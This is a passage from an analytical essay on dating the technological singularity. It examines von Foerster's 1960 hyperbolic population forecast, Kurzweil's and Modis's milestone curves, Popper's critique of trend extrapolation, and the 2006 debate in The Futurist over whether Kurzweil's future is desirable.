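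The critics can argue that forecasters are partly responsible for what they predict. If the date of the singularity depends partly on people's expectations, then a forecaster who presents it as inevitable is also campaigning for it, perhaps unknowingly, and others are entitled to ask who agreed to the goal. But the critics' claims can also influence what people do. Slaughter wants public institutions to assess powerful technologies before companies release them, and officials who believed Gidley that superintelligence was science fiction would have had little reason to start assessing it.

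## Dating a singularity from a curve

Forecasters usually date the singularity by extending a curve until it reaches infinity or a level they consider decisive. Slaughter and Gidley objected mainly to the worldview behind such forecasts, so their criticism doesn't settle whether the arithmetic works. The best-known early forecast of this kind concerned population rather than computers, and its date has passed.

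### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster wrote with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster's group thought people might be different because they can communicate, and so form coalitions against hunger, disease and bad weather. A larger population might therefore be better at keeping its members alive, in which case growth per person would increase with population size.

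Under ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate per person is a constant, *r*:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

A population *N* growing at 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. Because every doubling takes the same time, the population becomes enormous but remains finite at any date.

Now suppose that growth per person is itself proportional to the population. Total growth is then proportional to the population squared:

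d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*

Here *C* is a constant. Dividing by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, 1/*C*, every year. A line that falls steadily has to reach zero at some date *T*, so

1/*N* = (*T* − *t*)/*C*, and therefore *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*).

Under this hyperbolic growth, *N* becomes infinite when 1/*N* reaches zero. If *C* is 200 billion, the population is 2 billion a century before *T*, 4 billion fifty years before and 8 billion twenty-five years before. The doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and because each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a single century.

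Von Foerster's group did not simply assume the square. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and let the data determine the exponent, the constant and the date. The exponent came out at 2.01, and the formula was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, too wide for a particular Friday to have been meant seriously. The decimal part of the date does fall in mid-November, but *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains the choice of day as a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

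The paper gives the coefficient that links population to growth per person as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but its own equations imply about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The printed value comes from treating the 0.99 as 1. The error does not affect the date, which came directly from the fit.

The paper argued that the date was reliable because earlier rulers could have used the same formula to estimate it. Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended into the past, however, the formula put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the paper acknowledged.

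### How the curve failed

The formula matched the real population closely for more than thirty years. It gives 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and the real population stayed slightly above the curve for decades. A bibliography kept by Stuart Umpleby, a scholar of cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), includes a 1987 item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead of the curve in 1994. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it began to fall behind around 1993. The disagreement hardly matters, because the formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, almost exactly the real figure.

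The formula's predictions soon became badly wrong. At the start of 2020, 6.87 years remained until the predicted singularity. Raising 6.87 to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives a population of about 27 billion. The actual population was a little under 8 billion. By then the formula implied growth of 14 per cent a year, but the population was growing by about 1 per cent.

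The fit failed because growth per person, which had risen with population, peaked in the 1960s and has mostly fallen since. More people produced more food and better medicine, as the paper expected, but also better contraception, longer schooling and cities in which children cost more to raise, so parents chose to have fewer children. The formula had no term for this choice, and little in the two thousand years of data suggested it would happen.

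Near the end of the article, von Foerster's group called for a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold the population steady, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is roughly the reduction the article recommended, though the article is very unlikely to have caused it.

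Whether this counts as a failed forecast depends on what von Foerster meant. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, writes that the article caused a sensation in newspapers around the world, and that readers could not tell whether it was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern says he defended the article in print without ever breaking character. Rocha (2026), who discussed the article with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to a system that can adapt, and that people should control their numbers before the planet did.

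The article's subtitle supports Rocha, because it makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before. Demographers call such a statement a projection, whereas a forecast also claims that the condition will hold. Since a population can't be infinite, the projection proved that the trend had to end before late 2026. The safest conclusion to draw from any curve that reaches infinity on a certain date is that the trend will end before then. The curve doesn't show what will end the trend or whether the change will be pleasant.

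Yakovenko has since refitted the curve with better data. He finds that the population grew hyperbolically only from about 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030, and grew more slowly before that. He attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. The data diverge from the curve after 2000, so he instead projects a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This already looks too low, since the population is now around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the UN's. But the population is still growing by tens of millions a year, so growth would have to stop abruptly for it to peak by 2030.

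### Singularities in Big History

Scholars of Big History, who treat the universe, life and human society as one story, have found the same kind of curve in much longer records. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed turning points from the origin of life to the information revolution and found that the intervals between them shrank at a fairly regular rate. In a 2018 article in the *Journal of Big History*, Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and to one that Kurzweil had published. The curve for Panov's list reached infinity around 2027 and the curve for Kurzweil's around 2029, both close to von Foerster's date.

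Korotayev did not expect an explosion of technology in either year. He took the date as a sign that the long acceleration was ending and that change would then gradually slow. David LePoire, another writer on Big History, describes the same past as a set of nested S-shaped curves, which also allows for a slowdown. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa had said much the same about population. According to *Law of hyperbolic growth of the human population* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Kapitsa expected the slowdown to mirror the earlier growth, and critics accused him of relying too heavily on physics.

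The population curve supports Korotayev's reading, since growth slowed instead of continuing to accelerate. But the three dates are not independent measurements. Panov and Kurzweil both worked from lists of events that people now consider important, and such lists tend to converge on the time they are written. Population is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a choice of what to count, although the ancient figures are rough.

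In Eden's account, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second, in galaxies, plants, animals and aeroplanes, and finds that it has risen ever faster. He expects superintelligence to be the next step, but sees no reason to think it more important than earlier ones. Someone can therefore accept the acceleration, and even expect superintelligence, without expecting a break in history.

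### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is his theory that change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. People designed the first computers with pens and paper, for example, then used those computers to design better ones. In *The Singularity Is Near* he applied the law to six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of people with machines, and the spread of intelligence through the universe.

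His descriptions of the speed imply more than one kind of curve. Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book on human enhancement, extrapolates from one of them. At the rate of progress in 2000, all the technological achievements of the twentieth century would have taken only twenty years. The same amount of change would next take fourteen years, then seven, then three and a half. By the fifteenth step, the world would go through a century's worth of change in about eight hours.

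Bess is right to call this absurd but wrong to blame exponential growth. Exponential growth doubles at regular intervals, but here each interval is half as long as the last. Fourteen years, seven, three and a half and so on add up to 28, so progress becomes infinite in 2028, as population does in 2026 on von Foerster's curve. Kurzweil also says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is exponential. On that assumption, the rate in 2045 would be startling but finite, about 23 times the rate in 2000.

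An exponential curve doesn't single out a date, so Kurzweil gets 2045 by choosing a threshold. He estimates that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The date isn't very sensitive to this choice. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times too low makes the date only ten years too early, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. This is a strength of his method, but it protects him only against errors about the amount of computing power required. If machines also need an idea that nobody has had, extending the computing curve won't show when somebody will have it.

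### Modis and the 28 milestones

The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis tried to measure the acceleration with a list of milestones and came to the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) updates a calculation he first published in 2002. He collected lists of major events from thirteen sources and grouped the events into 28 milestones, which run from the Big Bang to the Internet and include the first multicellular life, the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, agriculture and the steam engine. Kurzweil used the same data in his 2005 book as evidence for accelerating change.

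Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Rearranged, this gives

complexity added = importance / time to the next milestone.

He then treated all 28 as equally important, since each source had supposedly listed only the most important events. The complexity each one added therefore depends only on the time until the next. The cluster around 1950, which includes the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, came 45 years before the Internet cluster of about 1995. With importance set at 1, the 1950 cluster added 1/45, or about 0.022 units of complexity. The Industrial Revolution cluster came 123 years before the next and added only 0.008.

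The formula calculates an event's complexity from the time until the next event, with shorter gaps giving higher values, and includes no separate measurement of complexity. Modis's data has no complexity value for the Internet because nobody knew the date of the next milestone, the 29th.

Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the values. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds more complexity than the last. On the logistic curve, total complexity follows an S-shape towards a ceiling, so the amount each milestone adds rises to a peak and then falls. The table gives the dates each fit implies for the next five milestones.

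| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis argued that none of the five milestones in the last column had happened, and that this counted against the singularity. He concluded that complexity is now at its peak and will soon begin to fall.

The last column is a weaker test of Kurzweil's prediction than it seems. Modis's curve is exponential in the *number* of the milestone, not in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the gaps after 2009 add up to about twelve years, and an unlimited number of milestones would have to arrive by about 2021. The fit that failed is therefore a hyperbola whose singularity comes 24 years before Kurzweil's. Its failure is good evidence against that hyperbola but little evidence about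 a singularity in 2045.

The difference between the fits also depends heavily on one gap between clusters. Modis notes that the fits describe the data about equally well except for the latest value, which the exponential overestimates. His table implies that the exponential would have put about 29 years between the 1950 cluster and the next, while his list has 45. Most of that discrepancy would disappear if historians had dated the digital revolution from the personal computers of the late 1970s.

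A milestone may already have arrived. Modis suggests a cluster of achievements for 2033, in fields including artificial intelligence, robotics and bioengineering. A future historian might well date the AI part of that cluster to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. That is about 11 years before the logistic date and 13 years after the exponential one, so it would hardly decide between the two curves.

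### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

Modis's difficulty is general, because a logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and bends away from it only as it approaches its ceiling. If the two curves start together and the logistic has reached a fraction *x* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*).

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic |
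|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

A logistic curve at 1 per cent of its ceiling is only about 1 per cent below an exponential with the same early growth, a gap much smaller than the errors in most historical data. Von Foerster's estimates typically differed from his curve by 7 per cent, and errors of that size would make the gap hard to see until the logistic had passed about 7 per cent of its ceiling. When the logistic reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. A forecaster who waits for clear evidence of a bend may not get it until much of the growth has happened.

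Bess rightly says that every exponential process in the real world eventually exhausts or disrupts itself, and gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. But a chain reaction in a bomb stops only after it has released enough energy to destroy a city, and progress in AI could similarly level off far above human ability. A ceiling rules out infinite growth but not a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense, which requires only enough growth for machines to surpass people.

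In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted notable AI systems from the 1950s to 2023 and fitted the total with the sum of several logistic (S-shaped) curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm. In their fit, the present wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

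Counting systems is a poor way to measure what they can do, because a program that proves a famous conjecture adds no more to the total than a mediocre chatbot. The midpoints are also suspicious because they fall at or near the end of the data. Jin's data end in 2023, and the fitted growth is fastest in 2024. Modis's list ends with the 28th milestone, which is also the centre of his logistic. Both may have happened to publish at the turning point, but when data show little or no bend, a logistic fit can't determine the ceiling well and can easily put the midpoint near the end of the data.

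Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but says that when one approaches its limit, another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. If each new technology arrives on time with a ceiling ten times higher than the last, the S-curves together look exponential. Jin and colleagues use almost the same model, but they forecast a decline because they add no curve after the present one, while Kurzweil assumes there will always be another. Neither the counts nor the curves can show who is right, because the answer depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

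### Who chooses the milestones

Critics have long suspected that Kurzweil's milestones reflect his own choices, since someone who already believes in acceleration can easily pick a few events from the distant past and many from the last century. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The events lay close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, and he took this as proof that the acceleration was not his invention.

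The reply answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but not the possibility that all fifteen lists share a bias toward recent events, which people know and care more about. The pattern is strong in Modis's combined list, which has 23 steps from the origin of life, 4 billion years before 2000, to the cluster dated a century before 2000. On average, each step reduces the distance to 2000 by a factor of about 2.1. A list with this pattern always converges on the date from which its compiler looks back. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the past in the same way would have listed the printing press and Columbus's voyage separately, and might have dated the singularity to 1500.

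Researchers could use encyclopaedias printed in 1800 and 1900 to test whether milestones cluster near the present because of how people remember history. If the important events in each encyclopaedia also cluster near its publication date, that explains much of the pattern. Some of the acceleration would still be real, because population and computing power did grow faster than before, and measuring them does not require choosing milestones.

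Modis answers a different complaint, that the Big Bang and the Internet don't belong in the same series. He reports that dropping the first two milestones would change the curves imperceptibly, and dropping everything before humans would change them little. But the result is much more sensitive to dates in the middle of the list. Because he averages clusters of events, he puts agriculture 19,200 years before 2000, some 8,200 years before the next milestone. Archaeologists usually date the beginnings of farming to a little under 12,000 years ago. Moving the milestone to 11,500 years before 2000 would reduce the gap to 500 years, and that alone would make his formula give agriculture 16 times as much complexity.

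### Trends, laws and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of forecasting in principle. *The Poverty of Historicism* appeared as a book in 1957, three years before von Foerster's group fitted their curve. In it, Popper attacked the belief that history obeys laws of development from which scholars can predict its course. He argued that a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, whereas a law of physics holds wherever its conditions are met. His example was population growth, which could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

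Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific means. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. Since knowledge affects history, history is unpredictable too. Vinge placed a similar limit on prediction at the arrival of superhuman minds, but Popper's argument applies equally to discoveries by ordinary people.

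*The same old historicism, now on AI* applies this criticism to Kurzweil. Perone, its author, says he objects only to the habit of presenting the predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves. He quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of exposure because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions. Kurzweil is better than Popper's prophets in this respect, because he has published dates and repeated them. If his prediction for 2029 fails, it will be hard to present it as a success.

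Horner goes much further in *Googling the Future*, arguing that technological forecasting is "conceptually and logically flawed" and essentially fraudulent. His main example is *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he says Kurzweil ignores the factors that limit growth and treats a temporary, local pattern as a principle of the universe. He also objects on ethical grounds that a future which *will* happen leaves people nothing to choose. He would rather study the technologies that people use.

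Horner's complaints about Kurzweil are reasonable, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. Whether growth will meet a limit and whether a pattern is temporary are factual questions, and forecasters can get them wrong without making a logical error. Horner also points to the long record of failed technological forecasts. That record is a good reason for doubt, but using it to predict that future forecasts will fail also extends a trend.

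Popper's argument allows some forecasts. If a trend lasts only as long as its conditions, a forecaster can name the conditions and check whether they still hold. A chip company can predict next year's output fairly well because it has already built the factory, ordered the machines and tested the design. A forecast for forty years ahead, like the one in Kurzweil's book, depends on conditions that nobody can inspect. If a trend has a 3 per cent chance of breaking each year, it has a 91 per cent chance of lasting three years but only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting forty.

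Distance in time isn't the only problem, because Popper's argument has most force when the result depends on an idea that nobody has had. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in fifteen years, and took thirteen. Nobody could have written out the genome in 1990, so its contents were unpredictable in just the way Popper described. But biologists could estimate when they would finish, because they had a method that worked in principle and mainly needed to make it faster and cheaper. People can also forecast fairly far ahead how quickly electric cars will replace petrol ones, because electric cars already exist and people know roughly how long petrol cars last.

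In 2005, superhuman intelligence was much closer to that case than to the genome, because researchers had no agreed method for building it and did not know how many new ideas they still needed. Kurzweil expected detailed brain scans to supply the missing design, but engineers instead used cheap computation to train neural networks on data.

These objections rule out confidence in a date for the singularity, but they don't show that the date is wrong. Someone can still argue that human-level AI by 2029 is likely, provided she treats this as a judgement of credibility and not as the output of a law. If machines reach that level in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast will have been correct, but whether it was also good in Flechtheim's sense will depend on how much of the progress came from the causes Kurzweil named.

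## The 2006 debate in The Futurist

In its March–April 2006 issue, *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society, ran a ten-page feature that covered two separate questions, when the events Kurzweil forecast might happen and whether they were desirable. Kurzweil wrote the main article, and five other people contributed shorter pieces, one of whom asked why anyone would pursue such a future.

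### The magazine and its readers

*The Futurist* was a magazine that had appeared since 1967 and came out every two months. According to the University of Michigan Library, it tried to be a neutral clearinghouse of ideas and took no stand on what the future would or should be like. Its contributors had included Margaret Mead, B. F. Skinner, Al Gore and Newt Gingrich. In Foresight Signals' *That Was Now, This Is Then*, Cindy Wagner, who worked on the magazine, remembers a letter from an adult-literacy teacher whose students were thrilled to read a magazine that didn't talk down to them.

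Slaughter (2008), in *Asleep at the wheel*, called the same simplicity watered-down "pop" futures and could not recall meeting anyone who was enthusiastic about the magazine. The society claimed some 25,000 members in more than 80 countries but would not give him newer figures, so he used the magazine's registered circulation, 17,500 in 2006. Every member received the magazine, so the true membership was probably closer to the lower number.

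Those readers mattered to the field's reputation. AAI Foresight reported that after the magazine closed at the end of 2014, members worried that they had lost the society's "ambassador", which they used to give to potential recruits. Slaughter complained that "post-human" fantasies received little criticism in the society, and the 2006 feature partly supports his complaint. It included one outright critic, but he had less than a page, and Kurzweil's reply to him took up much of the rest.

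### Kurzweil's three revolutions

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) described the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it would irreversibly alter human existence. He took the dates from his law of accelerating returns and divided the change into three overlapping revolutions. In genetics, doctors would learn to reprogram the body and virtually eliminate disease, and society would feel the full effects by 2020. In nanotechnology, engineers would rebuild bodies and brains molecule by molecule, with obvious effects by the mid to late 2020s. The third revolution, which he called robotics, was mainly about "strong" artificial intelligence, meaning machines that think better than people. He expected it in 2029.

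Kurzweil expected the revolutions to end in a merger of humans and machines. Billions of tiny robots in the blood and brain would destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and connect people's minds to machines and to one another. People would later leave their biological bodies and store backup copies of themselves. He thought the new intelligence should still count as human, because it would come from human civilisation and engineers would base it partly on the brain.

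Kurzweil also argued that people should want this. Two centuries earlier, life expectancy was about 35 years for women and 33 for men even in Sweden, where it was then highest. He thought only technology could address poverty, disease and pollution on the scale required. He accepted a few limits, and had joined Bill Joy in criticising the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome.

His position on control is harder to follow, because he wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled" but also wanted a careful course that would secure the benefits and manage the dangers. Perhaps he meant that people who had merged with the machines would not need to control them. In that case the merger would have to come first, but his timetable left little time for it, because he expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and strong AI about four years later.

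According to Kurzweil, people often go through three stages when they consider future technology. They feel wonder, then dread, and finally realise that the only responsible path is to pursue the benefits while managing the risks. These stages leave out people who understand the proposal and don't want it.

### Four sympathetic responses

J. Storrs Hall, chief scientist of a nanotechnology company, thought Kurzweil was too cautious. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he predicted that AI would arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, and that programs could easily learn for themselves within a decade. He was right that AI would come first, since neural networks did not need such scans.

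Hall's second point was about safety. Kurzweil had mostly avoided the problem of runaway AI by assuming that engineers would copy the human brain, including its morals. Hall agreed that this would be prudent but thought engineers were all too likely to take a shortcut without this safeguard. Companies already made decisions with software that no manager understood, and they would let it decide more as soon as doing so raised profits. Current language models fall between Hall's two cases. Their developers did not copy a brain but trained them on human writing, so the models can describe human morals without reliably acting on them.

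John Smart, who ran the small Acceleration Studies Foundation, thought Kurzweil too optimistic about biology. In *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), he foresaw nothing that would take people beyond their natural limits, because bodies are frail, slow to change and very complex. He added that by the time anyone could improve them substantially, people would have more interesting technology instead. His doubt has held up well so far, as the longest confirmed human life is still 122 years, a record set in 1997.

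Smart also wrote that human beings are "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of technological change. In chemistry, a selective catalyst favours one possible product over the others. If the metaphor is apt, people can't stop technological change but can influence its results, though Smart did not say how much.

The novelist Damien Broderick considered how people might behave if goods were plentiful. He expected computers to improve a thousandfold every decade and cheap molecular factories to end most shortages, provided someone could stop the factories from making lethal weapons for any child or psychopath. He worried that well-fed young men with nothing meaningful to do would form gangs and fight over status. He then suggested that the "strictly unforeseeable" changes of a singularity would probably overwhelm such predictable troubles. But if those changes are unforeseeable, nobody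 can know whether they would overwhelm gang warfare or make it worse.

Terry Grossman, a doctor in Denver, wrote about his patient Kurzweil, who took more than 200 supplement pills a day and could look up what he had eaten for lunch on a given date in 1989. Tests at Grossman's clinic put Kurzweil's biological age almost two decades below his real one. This is weak evidence for the programme because it concerns one patient and comes from a doctor who ran a longevity clinic and had written a book on the subject with Kurzweil. It does show that Kurzweil was acting on his forecast by trying to survive until the treatments arrived.

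### Eckersley asks why

Richard Eckersley, a population health researcher at the Australian National University, accepted for the sake of argument that the technology might work. In *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (2006), he wrote that he had sometimes asked audiences whether this kind of vision inspired or excited them, and almost nobody said yes. In his surveys over the previous decade, a shrinking minority of young people, between a fifth and a quarter, believed in technical fixes for human problems. A growing majority, about three-quarters, thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature.

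Eckersley asked why people should pursue Kurzweil's future, and said he meant the question sincerely. He doubted one possible answer, that life before modern technology was miserable. He argued that life expectancy had been low mainly because so many infants died, and that those who survived often had rich social and spiritual lives. He also thought it made no evolutionary sense for humans to have lived in misery until they discovered progress, since wild animals don't live that way.

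He next argued that people are healthy and happy when they have close relationships, a sense of belonging and something that gives their lives meaning. He saw almost no connection between these and the world Kurzweil described. Gidley's later case for human-centred futures starts from a similar view of what people need.

Finally, Eckersley challenged Kurzweil's suggestion that technological evolution might continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips", which he took to mean that people were destined to advance that far. He asked who or what had ordained this. Biological evolution had not, and technology could not yet make its own plans. Many religious people would deny that God had ordained it, and some might oppose the project violently. The remaining possibility was human choice, but his surveys suggested that people had not chosen this future.

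The argument about evolution is the weakest part of Eckersley's case. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, whether or not they enjoy their lives, and many wild animals starve or get eaten while young. Eckersley also treats infant mortality as a statistical correction, although the survivors whose lives he calls rich included the parents who buried those children. But his question doesn't depend on the past having been pleasant, since people can be grateful for antibiotics and still see no reason to replace their bodies.

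### What the surveys measured

Eckersley's best-documented evidence comes from a 1995 study by an Australian government advisory council. Eckersley's *Dreams and expectations* describes the study's two parts: eight workshops in which 150 young people developed scenarios for Australia in 2010, and a national poll of 800 people aged 15 to 24. He gives the results in a chapter of a book on youth futures that Inayatullah (2002) edited with Gidley.

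The poll offered two statements about the twenty-first century. Fifty-five per cent chose the statement that overpopulation, environmental destruction, disease and conflict were leading to a time of crisis, and 41 per cent chose the statement that economic and technological development would bring peace and prosperity. Another question described two versions of Australia. Sixty-three per cent expected a fast-paced, competitive society devoted to the individual and to wealth, but 81 per cent preferred a greener, more stable society built on cooperation, community and family. These two figures add up to 144 per cent, so at least 44 per cent must have expected the competitive society but preferred the greener one.

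Eckersley distinguishes between expected, promised and preferred futures. The promised future is one of unlimited growth and new technology. He found that young people did not believe it would give them what they wanted or solve the problems they expected. He also feared that the expected future could be self-fulfilling, as people became more mistrustful and self-reliant to cope with the society they saw coming.

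These results are good evidence that many young Australians disliked where their country was heading, but weaker evidence about their views on the singularity. Neither description of Australia mentioned technology, so someone who wanted both brain implants and strong communities would probably have chosen the greener society. Eckersley writes that visions of the future may reflect the present as much as they express expectations, and Australia had high unemployment in 1995. His informal question to audiences came closer to Kurzweil's proposal, but people who attend a talk by Eckersley aren't a random sample.

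In a follow-up dated 2 February 2006, Eckersley added a finding that complicates his case. Almost 70 per cent of the young people had said science and technology offered the best hope of meeting future challenges. They worried about who would control the technology, and were almost twice as likely to expect governments to use it to watch and regulate people as to expect it to strengthen democracy.

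### Kurzweil's answer

In *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote mainly about the past. He wrote that two hundred years ago people had no antibiotics or understanding of sanitation, and that one infection could ruin a family. He considered Thomas Hobbes's description of life as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short" accurate. He claimed that, even excluding infant deaths, life expectancy was in the thirties, and that the deaths of Schubert at 31 and Mozart at 35 were typical.

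The claim about life expectancy is wrong. The Swedish figures in his article, 35 and 33 years, are measured from birth, so excluding infants must raise them. In western Europe around 1800, people who reached twenty lived on average into their late fifties.

Kurzweil did better on relationships. He pointed out that people use the telephone and the Internet to stay close, and that social networks create communities around shared interests. These examples counter the view that technology always isolates people, but they don't show that the particular technologies in his article would help. A person can value phone calls to her sister without wanting their minds connected. He also called electronic communication highly democratising, but did not address the young people's fear that governments would use it for surveillance.

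Kurzweil ended by saying that Eckersley would not be around for long if he stuck to his philosophy, and that he hoped Eckersley would use future life-extending treatments. The joke contains his best argument, which is that people who reject the singularity when they hear it described as a whole might accept every step towards it, beginning with a cancer drug and then perhaps an implant that prevents dementia. The treatments they accept when they are ill may be better evidence of what they want than their answers to a poll at nineteen.

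Eckersley could answer that people can make many separate choices without choosing the combined result, just as commuters who each buy a car haven't chosen the traffic jam. Kurzweil doesn't mention the surveys or the question of who decided on this destiny in his reply, so he leaves the main objection unanswered.

### Smart's proposal for a new branch of futures work

In his response, Smart praised Kurzweil for a major contribution to the literature on "acceleration studies", a field that Smart was trying to found. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which he set up in 2003, defines the field as the scientific study of accelerating change as a universal process. In *How ASF Benefits You*, the foundation lists it beside strategic foresight as a separate line of research. Researchers would distinguish things that keep accelerating, such as computation, from those that rise and fall, such as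 share prices and political moods.

This was a reasonable idea for a speciality. Someone who could explain why computing improves much faster than batteries or medicine would know more about the future than someone who only extrapolates the trends. Smart thought other futurists were neglecting the subject. The Acceleration Studies Foundation says in its *ASF Community Directory* that many foresight groups have not carefully considered accelerating change, and that it hopes to make them "accelaware".

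The foundation held conferences at Stanford University each year from 2003 to 2005, then spent two years studying virtual worlds. In 2008 it turned to a broader theory in which the universe resembles a living thing, partly unpredictable like evolution and partly predictable like the growth of an embryo. Smart concluded that advanced civilisations shrink into ever denser and more virtual forms, whereas Kurzweil expected them to spread through space. From 2015 the group also concentrated on teaching foresight. Its original website is now an archive, where the graduate courses in acceleration studies appear only as a plan.

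After two decades, the group still describes the foundation as the only organisation devoted mainly to the scholarly study of accelerating change, which suggests that the speciality did not catch on. The group also admits on its site that science has yet to validate the processes it proposes. It was still looking for a sponsor for the most testable part of the programme, a project to explain why some technologies improve faster than others.

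Futurists in the wider field used Smart's directory of courses. *professionalising foresight*, a paper on the state of the profession, cites his foundation for the number of graduate programmes in the subject. But they did not adopt acceleration as a field of study.

### Drawing a line around futurism

In July 2009, singularity advocates drew criticism from a fellow transhumanist, Mike Treder of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) warned that people who insist that a momentous but uncertain event will happen, especially if they call it inevitable, invite the charge that they lack rigour. He asked why anyone should believe their other claims if they can't restrain themselves on this subject.

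The warning is about reputation, but calling an event inevitable also means deciding in advance that no setback will count as evidence against it. Someone who gives it a 70 per cent chance can still lower the figure when research stalls. Treder weakened the argument by extending it to people who merely insist that a singularity is possible, since he himself thought it reasonable to expect "some sort of intelligence-driven discontinuity", probably before 2100.

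He also complained that some advocates assumed the event would be good, or that a few clever people could make it "friendly" without interference from voters and regulators. Others, he said, seemed to think that a superintelligence would soon solve poverty and climate change, so nobody needed to work on them now. Readers objected in the comments that he had taken his definition of a believer from a text that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned. One pointed out that it is inconsistent to accuse the same people of believing both that a good outcome is certain and that it requires careful management. Another replied that far more people knew the idea from Kurzweil than from Yudkowsky's circle, so the popular version deserved an answer.

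Two years later, a group of professional futurists made fun of the idea instead. In August 2011 the researcher Noah Raford opened a shared online presentation called "The Singularity is Boring" and invited colleagues to add slides. According to the Institute for the Future's *Grumpy, Happy Collaboration*, the contributors invented the Crapularity, the Singaporularity and the Zizekularity, in which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek is right about everything. They included Candy, who had helped design Hawaii's tongue-in-cheek singularity clinic. The open version grew to almost 70 slides.

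The post's writer, who also contributed, accuses singularity advocates of messianic zeal and intolerance of criticism, and says that what the popular media call futures and foresight "bears no resemblance" to the work of academic and professional futurists. The writer admits to generalizing and declines to discuss the arguments for or against a singularity. The post therefore distinguishes the two groups by manners and taste. A solemn person can be right about AI, and a joke about Singapore doesn't show otherwise. However, inventing dozens of rival futures is closer to what these futurists teach than defending a single one.

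### Likelihood, desirability and standing

Events can settle the disagreements about what is likely to happen. Hall and Kurzweil disagreed about whether developing AI would require detailed brain scans, and Smart and Kurzweil disagreed about how far medicine could extend the body's limits.

Eckersley and Kurzweil disagreed about what is desirable, and a better survey would help clarify the question. Researchers could describe the steps separately, such as a drug that slows ageing, an implant that restores memory, and a life without a biological body, and ask people in several countries which they would want for themselves and which they would want everyone to have. The answers would show at which step most people stop being in favour. They would not show whether the majority was wise, but Kurzweil would have to say whom he meant by "we" when he spoke of what "we" will do.

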